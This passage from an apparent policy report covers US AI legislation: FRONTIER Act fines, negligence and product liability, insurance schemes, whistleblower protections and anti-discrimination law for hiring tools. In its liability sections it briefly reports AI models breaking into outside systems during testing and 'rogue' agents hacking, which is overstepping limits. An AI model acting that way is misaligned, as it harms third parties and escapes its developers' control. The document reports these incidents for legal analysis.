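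Such a rule would face a constitutional challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled that the government could not make a mathematician get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program, because the code was a form of speech. The full court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding precedent. Model weights also have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because people cannot read a trillion numbers and learn from them as they can from code. Even so, a law that required approval to publish weights would be more likely to survive in court if it included clear criteria, a short deadline for the government's decision and quick access to a judge.

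## Who would answer when something goes wrong?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. None of that money would go to people harmed by a model. They would have to sue under state negligence and product liability law, which judges have only begun to apply to AI. Several bills would make such lawsuits easier, but Congress has passed none of them. The FRONTIER Act also leaves out the whistleblower protection that its sponsors put in their June draft, so employees who know about a danger before anyone else have less protection.

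### Fines and prison terms

The amounts below come from the text that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives.

| What the company does | Maximum penalty | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a disclosure, reporting or audit duty, or fails to follow its own safety framework | $1 million per violation per day | U.S. Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in |
| Runs a frontier model without registering (large developers) | $10,000 a day | The same |
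| Denies its independent verification organisation (IVO) access, or fails to respond to its report (very large developers) | $1 million per violation per day | The same |
| Violates an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | U.S. Attorney General |
| Wilfully violates an emergency order, or directs someone else to | $1 million per violation, 10 years in prison, or both | Federal prosecutors |

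If the U.S. Attorney General sues over the same violations as a state, the state's case must wait until the federal one ends. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore delay a tougher state case by filing a lenient one of its own.

If a very large developer sends an incident report 30 days late, the fine could reach $30 million, because each day counts as a separate violation with a fine of up to $1 million. A company that only just qualifies as very large, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the fine would cost it a little over a fifth of its revenue for those 30 days. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it would be less than 1 percent.

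The state maximums are much lower. If a court treated the late report as one violation, a developer would owe at most $1 million in California, or $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes the same contrast in the June draft, which had the same daily fines.

These are maximum penalties, and a judge could impose far less. But the bill doesn't list factors for judges to consider, such as a company's size or whether it made an honest mistake. The FRONTIER Act's penalties apply to every frontier developer, including the smaller ones that are exempt from California's. A start-up with $20 million in revenue could owe $30 million for a late report.

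Even a penalty of $10 million a day might not deter the largest companies. A company earning $50 billion a year, half of it from one model, would take in about $68 million a day by ignoring an order to suspend that model. The threat of prison is a much better deterrent, because an executive who ignores the order can't pass a prison term on to shareholders. A judge who found a violation would also have to order the company to comply.

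The fines apply to broken rules whether or not anyone gets hurt, so they are useful against a company that was careless but happened to cause no harm. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* describes a state bill that works in a similar way. Under that bill, children can sue only if they have suffered actual harm, but the attorney general can seek a penalty regardless. The drawback is that a developer that followed its plan and filed its reports on time would owe nothing under the FRONTIER Act, even if its model caused 60 deaths.

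### Suing under today's law

The Trump administration prefers to handle AI safety through lawsuits rather than new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, although experts doubt that existing law covers AI agents that act on their own. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects fights over who pays. The basic argument for liability, made in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), is sound. A company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to find the danger before it releases a model.

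To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a harm the law compensates. Product liability depends more on the product than on the maker's conduct. The plaintiff has to show a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings, and under strict liability even a careful company can lose.

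For a long time it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The most important AI ruling on this came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* recounts that the federal judge let her product liability claim proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the judge's reasoning.

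In the same month, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The judge found, among other things, that OpenAI had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them, and that Walters had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently. Other plaintiffs will have the same difficulty, because few people outside the leading laboratories know what a developer could have done.

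Juries have been more willing to hold companies responsible. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system, although the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing apps that had harmed a young user.

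The break-ins of 2026 would be harder cases. The security company whose database Anthropic's Mythos 5 entered during a test could easily prove the cause from Anthropic's own records. But many states don't let a stranger recover purely financial losses for negligence, and judges disagree about whether copied or corrupted data counts as damaged property. Product liability would be hard to apply because it normally requires a product to have been sold or distributed, and here the developer was testing its own model. The main federal hacking law lets some victims sue, but only over intentional intrusions, and nobody at Anthropic intended one.

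Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 address this gap. A bill from Hawley and Sen. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking in civil and criminal court, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Its supporters argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Civil liability is easy to defend, since the victims did nothing wrong and the developer was in the best position to prevent the attack. Criminal liability needs more care because prosecutors normally have to prove a guilty state of mind, and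 it would be unfair to jail an engineer for an attack that nobody intended unless the engineer was at least reckless.

### What the AI LEAD Act would make a plaintiff prove

Hawley and Durbin's AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would write product liability for AI into federal law. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley points out that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and asks why AI should be different. The bill covers almost any kind of AI system, so it would reach far more companies than the bills on frontier models. Under the official text from the Senate Judiciary Committee, people could bring class actions.

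A developer could be liable for defective design, failure to warn or breaking an express warranty, and in some cases under strict liability, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). In a typical design case, the plaintiff would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed and that the defect caused the harm. For example, if a chatbot encouraged a child to take a dangerous dose of medicine, the parents might show that a rival product refused the same request.

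The text on congress.wiki relaxes these requirements in two situations. If the design was "manifestly unreasonable", the plaintiff would not need to show an alternative. A court could also infer a defect from the circumstances, without proof of a specific fault, if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from other causes. This would help plaintiffs a great deal in AI cases, because even the developer often can't explain why a model did something.

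A company that deploys an AI system could also be liable under the bill if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer might have to pay all the damages in its place. The deployer could try to recover the developer's share later, but a hospital using a free model from a foreign laboratory would have little chance of collecting. Developers could not use their contracts to make deployers waive their rights.

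The rule about inferring a defect applies to defects that existed "at the time of sale or distribution", which fits a chatbot on the market but not the unreleased Anthropic model that broke into a company's application. The bill's definition of a deployer includes a developer running its own system, but Anthropic had neither modified that model for a customer nor deliberately misused it. So the AI LEAD Act would probably do little for the victims of an accident during internal testing.

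### The duty of care in the Senate talks

The proposal senators were negotiating in September would instead require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Three days later, Rozen reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that companies had taken reasonable steps and send government auditors to test the products. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean.

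Nothing in those reports suggests that a victim could sue under the new duty, and none could if only the Commerce Secretary can enforce it. A victim could still cite a breach of the duty in an ordinary negligence suit, since courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as evidence of carelessness. The victim would then have to show that the developer skipped a reasonable precaution, that this caused the harm, and that Congress meant to prevent that kind of harm.

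Because a duty of care doesn't list its requirements in advance, it can cover a cheap safeguard that no checklist includes and that the FRONTIER Act's benefit-against-risk standard would let a company skip. This also means nobody knows beforehand exactly what the duty requires, which is the usual complaint about it. An agency could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of precautions it expects, as long as following them didn't automatically excuse a company from doing more.

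Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, went further in a nearly 300-page draft released in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says it combines a duty of care with negligence, strict liability and joint liability. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

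Liability is more likely to get a hearing in the next Congress. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Democrats were preparing bills on it in November. Trump said in September that the government already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, so he might veto a new liability law even though his administration favours lawsuits.

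### Immunity in exchange for safety work

Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they met certain conditions. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls ordinary liability a "stick" and immunity a "carrot" that companies earn through outside audits and disclosure. In principle, a company that can't lose a lawsuit over its own test results has less reason to hide them.

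Lummis's RISE Act is the main federal example. It would give developers immunity from civil liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools at work. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their models and tell professionals about known failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill assumes that a trained professional will catch the model's mistakes, which is reasonable for a tool that drafts a contract but less so for one that reads scans faster than any doctor could check them.

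Some state bills offer a safe harbour to companies that follow risk management practices such as NIST's framework, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in injury and property-damage suits.

The FRONTIER Act gives immunity to the verifiers (IVOs) but not to the developers. To hold an IVO liable, someone hurt by a model it assessed would need "clear and convincing" evidence of wilful misconduct, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct. A favourable IVO report would not block a lawsuit against the developer, although the developer's lawyers would certainly show it to the jury.

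The July bill also lets states apply general laws that don't target AI developers, which should preserve ordinary negligence claims. The June draft was clearer because it expressly kept "common law remedies". The difference matters because the July bill uses the word "requirements", and the Supreme Court has sometimes read a ban on state "requirements" to cover the duties that courts impose in lawsuits.

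Full immunity is a bad deal for the public because it removes developers' reason to do more than the conditions for immunity require, and it leaves victims to bear the losses from accidents those conditions failed to prevent. Limited immunity is easier to accept. For instance, a developer with a good record of outside checks could be exempt from punitive damages but still have to compensate anyone it hurt.

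### Disasters no company could pay for

The most common worry about relying on lawsuits is that cause is hard to prove. If a terrorist used advice from a chatbot to make a weapon, the developer would argue that the terrorist could have found the same advice elsewhere, and was to blame anyway. The developer may be the only one with records that could settle the first point. Unpredictable behaviour by the model is a smaller obstacle than people often assume. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the claim that it prevents proof of causation. Courts already deal with unpredictable causes, such as animals and falling trees, by asking whether someone should have guarded against that general kind of harm. Congress could help by requiring developers to keep detailed logs and letting juries assume that any logs a company destroyed would have counted against it.

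A disaster whose losses exceed the company's assets is a much harder problem. The model imagined earlier has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, so the expected loss to the public is $1 billion a year. But if the developer has only $50 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million a year. Removing the danger for $100 million a year would save the public ten times that amount, but the company would spend twice what it saved.

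Ordinary insurance won't fill the gap. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes. Some insurers are already reducing their coverage of smaller AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Many states also forbid insurance against punitive damages.

Congress could require AI developers to carry insurance, as it did for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owner of each large reactor now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the reactor owners contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. With that much at stake, an insurer would inspect AI developers' precautions and charge careless developers more. A shared fund would also give each developer a reason to watch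 the others.

A fund like the nuclear industry's would suit AI poorly because it would have few contributors. The nuclear fund draws on more than 90 reactors, while the United States has about five frontier developers. If each developer owed $10 billion, the fund would cover 5 percent of a trillion-dollar loss. The nuclear law also caps what the industry has to pay and leaves Congress to decide how to cover losses above the cap, so taxpayers bear the risk of the worst accidents. Compulsory insurance makes sense for large accidents, but it would not make a company take proper account of the risk of an enormous one.

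Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a more ambitious remedy in 2024: when a company causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, make it pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 10 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 million of damage. The developer bears $50 million of the $1 billion expected loss, which leaves $950 million a year that it can ignore. To make up the difference, each small accident would have to cost it:

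$950 million ÷ 0.10 = $9.5 billion

The company could pay that without going bankrupt, and the threat would exist long before any catastrophe. But the award would be 950 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. It has let courts also consider harm that could have happened, though probably not to this extent. The sum also depends on the probability of a disaster, which nobody can measure.

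A public fine for dangerous near misses looks more practical, because Congress could set the amounts in advance and a prosecutor would not need a plaintiff with a large loss. Trahan's November revisions would at least require developers to report near misses. Without those reports, juries and prosecutors would not hear about most near misses.

### Employees who speak up

Employees may know about a weakness months before a regulator does, as some at OpenAI reportedly did before the Hugging Face break-in. Federal law only partly protects employees who report such weaknesses. An employee of a publicly traded company who reports fraud against shareholders has a strong claim if the company retaliates, but training a dangerous model isn't fraud, and in most states it breaks no AI law.

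The June draft would have filled part of this gap. It barred AI companies from retaliating against employees or contractors who lawfully reported a violation of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. A company that retaliated would have had to reinstate the person, pay double their lost wages with interest, and cover other damages and legal costs. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (2026) presented this as a way to make the leading state protections national.

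The July bill dropped whistleblower protections. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says the new text gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. That slightly overstates the problem, because employees could use the bill's channel for incident reports from the public, but the bill would not stop a company from firing them for it. State protections would probably survive, since the bill overrides state rules about what developers disclose, not about how they treat their staff. Engineers in California or Illinois would therefore have some protection, while those in New York would have less because its frontier law has no section on whistleblowers.

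Obernolte also sponsors the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so he may have seen no need to cover the subject twice. That bill improves on the June draft in one important way by protecting people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. Employers could not use contracts or private arbitration to take these rights away. The House and Senate versions were both introduced in May 2025 and had not advanced by June 2026.

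Companies object that a disgruntled employee could leak trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. A 2016 federal law partly addresses this by letting people reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Congress could extend that protection to reports of serious dangers and still let companies sue anyone who gave the same material to a competitor.

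A more basic limit is that double back pay may be a small part of what senior AI researchers would lose, since they often hold shares worth many times their salary. The Securities and Exchange Commission handles a similar problem by giving people who report violations 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their tips lead to large penalties. If Congress applied that range to the $30 million fine for a late incident report, an employee who revealed the delay would receive $3 million to $9 million.

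## What does discrimination law already require of AI systems?

The main federal discrimination laws are decades older than modern AI, but none exempts decisions made by software, so a company that may not reject people because of their race or sex may not use software to do so. In employment and housing, these laws also restrict rules that look neutral but exclude one group without good reason. The Trump administration has largely stopped enforcing that restriction, so private lawsuits and state laws now matter more. Most discrimination law applies to the organisation that uses an AI system on people, and seldom to the company that built the underlying model.

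### Treatment and impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate statutes protect workers aged 40 and over and people with disabilities. The Fair Housing Act covers renting and selling homes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. A lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons, and under federal rules, "your score was too low" is not specific enough. A bank that cannot explain its model's decisions therefore has a legal problem even if nobody alleges bias.

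Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment laws, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup, alleging that the company had set its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant had resubmitted the same application with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company settled for $365,000.

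Few employers tell their software to discriminate. More often, a model learns from past decisions that a harmless-looking detail, such as an unbroken work history, goes with success, and that detail is rarer in one group. This is called disparate impact, meaning discrimination shown by a rule's unequal effects, without proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. Congress added disparate impact to Title VII in 1991.

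Suppose an employer's screening model marks people down for gaps in employment, and fewer women get through. The case would have three steps, which the Justice Department sets out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. A rejected woman must identify a particular practice and show that it causes the disparity. If nobody can separate the parts of the decision process, a court may treat the whole process as one practice, which helps when a model combines hundreds of details.
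2. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". It might show that people with gaps really do perform worse in this job.
3. Even then, she can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact on women.

AI may make it easier for a job applicant who sues to show that the employer had a less discriminatory alternative. A developer can often train several versions of a model that are about equally accurate but affect groups differently. But AI makes it harder for her to show that the hiring process disadvantaged her group in the first place, because applicants rarely know that software scored them, let alone how it scored everyone else. Age cases are easier for employers to defend, since they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

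### The four-fifths test

Federal guidelines from 1978 give a quick way to spot a possible disparity. Divide the selection rate of the group that does worse by the rate of the group that does best. If a hiring tool selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the calculation is:

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

Agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.80.

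A low ratio is a warning sign and not proof of unlawful discrimination, because the employer may still justify the tool at the second step. Chance can also produce a low ratio, especially in a small group. A tool that picked six of ten men and four of ten women would have an even lower ratio, 0.67, but gaps that large often arise by chance with so few people. With 100 men and 100 women, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 60 men to 42 women only about once in a hundred times.

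Passing the four-fifths test also proves little. If a tool selects 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold, yet chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The guidelines recognize that passes and failures can both mislead, and courts usually want a statistical analysis as well as the ratio.

### The retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order told agencies such as the EEOC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to "deprioritize" enforcement, according to *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical account by the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*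 (2025) describes the same instruction approvingly. The order also directed officials to review pending cases that relied on disparate-impact liability.

The agencies have carried out much of the order. In December 2025, the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the Transportation Department did the same on 10 June 2026, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's tracker lists similar steps elsewhere, and Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* describes a similar retreat by financial regulators.

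| Area | What federal agencies have done | What private people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The EEOC told its staff in September 2025 to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact | Sue under Title VII |
| Housing | The housing department proposed to drop disparate impact from its rules | Sue under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 |
| Credit | Financial regulators have moved away from disparate impact | Sue, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows such claims |
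| Programmes with federal funding | Several departments have removed disparate impact from their rules | Sue only over intentional discrimination, under a 2001 Supreme Court decision |

The last row shows the largest loss. Patients can't sue under the civil rights law on federal funding over a disparity nobody intended, such as when a hospital that takes federal money uses a model that wrongly gives Black patients lower priority. Only the agencies could have acted against such disparities, and several have now given up that power.

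Workers already bring most employment discrimination lawsuits themselves. The EEOC filed only about 97 lawsuits over substantive issues in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the law firm Littler (2026), and a similar number the year before. But the EEOC can demand an employer's hiring records before anyone sues, and a rejected applicant cannot. In July 2026 the EEOC also proposed to stop collecting employers' regular reports on the race and sex of their workforces. Without those reports, patterns of discrimination across a company would be harder to notice.

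The four-fifths test may soon lose the EEOC's official backing. The commission submitted for White House review a plan to withdraw its 1978 guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the withdrawal is projected to take effect in January 2027 and that other agencies could keep using the guidelines. Any plaintiff's expert could still use the test's calculation.

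The Office of Legal Counsel gave the reasoning for the withdrawal on 9 June 2026, when it told the EEOC that the guidelines were unconstitutional. In its view, disparate impact is only a way to uncover hidden intent, so an employer should win at the second step if its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Nearly every hiring model would pass this test, because a model that predicts performance even slightly better than chance is helpful.

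The office mainly worries that employers will discriminate to avoid liability. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself unlawful. A developer that retrains a model to shrink a racial gap could face the same accusation, because the office regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if it is meant to alter the racial balance.

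That is a difficulty for anyone trying to make a model fairer, but *Ricci* does not go as far as the office does. The Court said that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. Choosing a fairer model before using it looks much more like designing a fair test than like cancelling results people have already earned. The office's opinion is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 statute, because "necessity" is a much stricter standard than "convenient".

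The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and private claims under Title VII continue unless courts decide otherwise. The office relies partly on recent Supreme Court decisions about race in drawing voting districts, which suggest that the justices could be receptive to its argument.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of whether a software vendor can be liable for discrimination began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers who used its software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

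Mobley's Title VII claim against Workday was difficult because the law applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday had not been hiring for itself. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. But she let Mobley argue that it was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to its software. She wrote that treating software differently from a human decision-maker "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination at that stage and let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

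In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to join an age discrimination collective action, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Those claims may prove important because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under the state's employment discrimination law.

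Workday responded on 10 November 2026 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes in detail. One opposes nationwide classes that could cover millions of applicants alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. The other asks the judge to break up the age collective. Workday argues that:

- employers make the decisions, and each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them;
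- for the great majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them at all;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained none, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections;
- applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that did not.

The first argument is the hardest for the plaintiffs to answer, because there may be no single practice to test if hundreds of employers used different settings for different jobs. The comparison of employers is weaker than it seems, since most job applications end in rejection or silence no matter who reviews them. Individual accounts can't establish whether older people fared relatively worse at employers that had the AI turned on, which is the question that matters. It is unsurprising that applicants have no proof of a score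 they were never shown.

The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually, and few will pay a lawyer to contest a single rejection. The age claim could also fail because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age statute does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

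### Colorado starts again

States can act where federal agencies no longer do. In July 2025, for example, Massachusetts obtained a $2.5 million settlement from the student lender Earnest after alleging that its AI lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Some states have also written rules specifically for AI.

The most ambitious state law was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Deployers would also have needed risk-management programmes and regular impact assessments. The legislature moved the starting date from February to June 2026. Then xAI sued, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

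The old Act never took effect. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and concentrates on telling people what happened to them:

- A deployer must give notice that it uses AI to help make an important decision.
- If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the AI played.
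- The person can have incorrect data corrected and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and may not simply accept the software's answer.
- The developer must give deployers documents on the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations.

A woman rejected by the tool that selected 60 men and 42 women would learn from the notice that AI had influenced the decision, but she would not learn those two numbers. The notice would still be useful because, in a case like Mobley's, it would be evidence that the software had scored her.

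Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time. The attorney general's office also says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least 12 months after the final rules. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law.

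### Illinois, Texas and New York City

Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in hiring and other decisions about workers if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers also may not use postal codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, and must tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. An Illinois employer using the hiring tool with the 0.70 ratio could therefore break the law even if nobody intended to discriminate.

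In Texas it probably would not, at least under the AI statute that took effect on the same day. That law bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Only the attorney general can enforce it. This protects careful companies from liability for accidents, but it also rewards those that never check, since an employer that doesn't know about a disparity can hardly have intended it. (Title VII still applies in Texas, so the employer is not safe from a private federal suit.)

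Since October 2026, Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, relies on public disclosure. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that the tool will be used. The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as in the four-fifths test, for sex and for race. But the law sets no passing score, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

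Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or heavily influence a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do.

In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies that the city's consumer protection department had already examined. They found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance, while the department had found one. The department had received only two complaints in two years, but candidates can't easily complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

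Penalties go up to $1,500 per violation for each day, as Mills notes, but the risk of a fine is small if nobody checks for violations. Publishing the results may be a greater risk, because a ratio of 0.70 on a company's own website gives a plaintiff much of the evidence needed for the first step of a disparate-impact case. An audit law would work better if a regulator received every result and could ask for missing ones.

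### When the government is the deployer

An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, for instance to help decide who gets a benefit. Under the memorandum, AI counts as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in realistic conditions and write an impact assessment that covers effects on privacy and civil rights. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who run it, make sure people can intervene, and offer those affected a way to appeal.

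Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by explaining in writing why it would increase risk or get in the way of critical work. The rules don't cover national security systems. The Biden administration's version also told agencies specifically to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The current list is still stricter than the rules for most private employers, few of whom have to test a hiring tool before using it. But a memorandum gives the public no right to sue, and the next OMB director can rewrite it.

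A companion memorandum covers what agencies buy. Under another, from December 2025, agency contracts for large language models must require the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. This is one of the few federal rules on bias that directly affects the makers of general-purpose models, but it covers political slant, not whether a model ranks women below men.

### The company behind the model

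Suppose a small firm pastes 200 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten. If the chatbot favours men, the firm is legally responsible as the employer. The chatbot's maker did not choose anyone, has no employment relationship with the applicants and may never learn that its product was used this way. Mobley's theory would be difficult to extend to the chatbot's maker. An employer can plausibly delegate part of its hiring to Workday, which sells software for handling job applications, but the chatbot's maker has not agreed to take on that work.

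The fault may nevertheless lie in the model. In a 2024 study, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington gave three open-weight language models comparable CVs with different names. The models favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests. Those models are old now, but a flaw in one popular model can still reappear at thousands of employers. None of these employers trained the model, and few have enough applicants to detect a pattern.

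Colorado's new law places few demands on AI developers. It excludes a chatbot that nobody markets or configures for important decisions, provided that an acceptable use policy forbids using its output for them. It also excludes a developer whose component ends up in a hiring tool without the developer's knowledge. When someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws, a developer is liable under the new provisions only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended or advertised.

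There are good reasons to start with the deployer. It knows what the job requires, sets the cut-off score and has the records of who got through, and a model that is fair for choosing accountants may be unfair for choosing firefighters. But a deployer can't correct a model it can't examine. Colorado handles this fairly sensibly when a vendor sells a tool for hiring. It requires the vendor to hand over its documentation, divides fault between the two companies and voids contracts that shift the cost of one company's discrimination onto the other. A firm that uses a chatbot not sold for hiring gets none of that help. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill in Congress, would narrow this gap by giving developers duties of their own.

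## What fairness rules have been proposed for the whole country?
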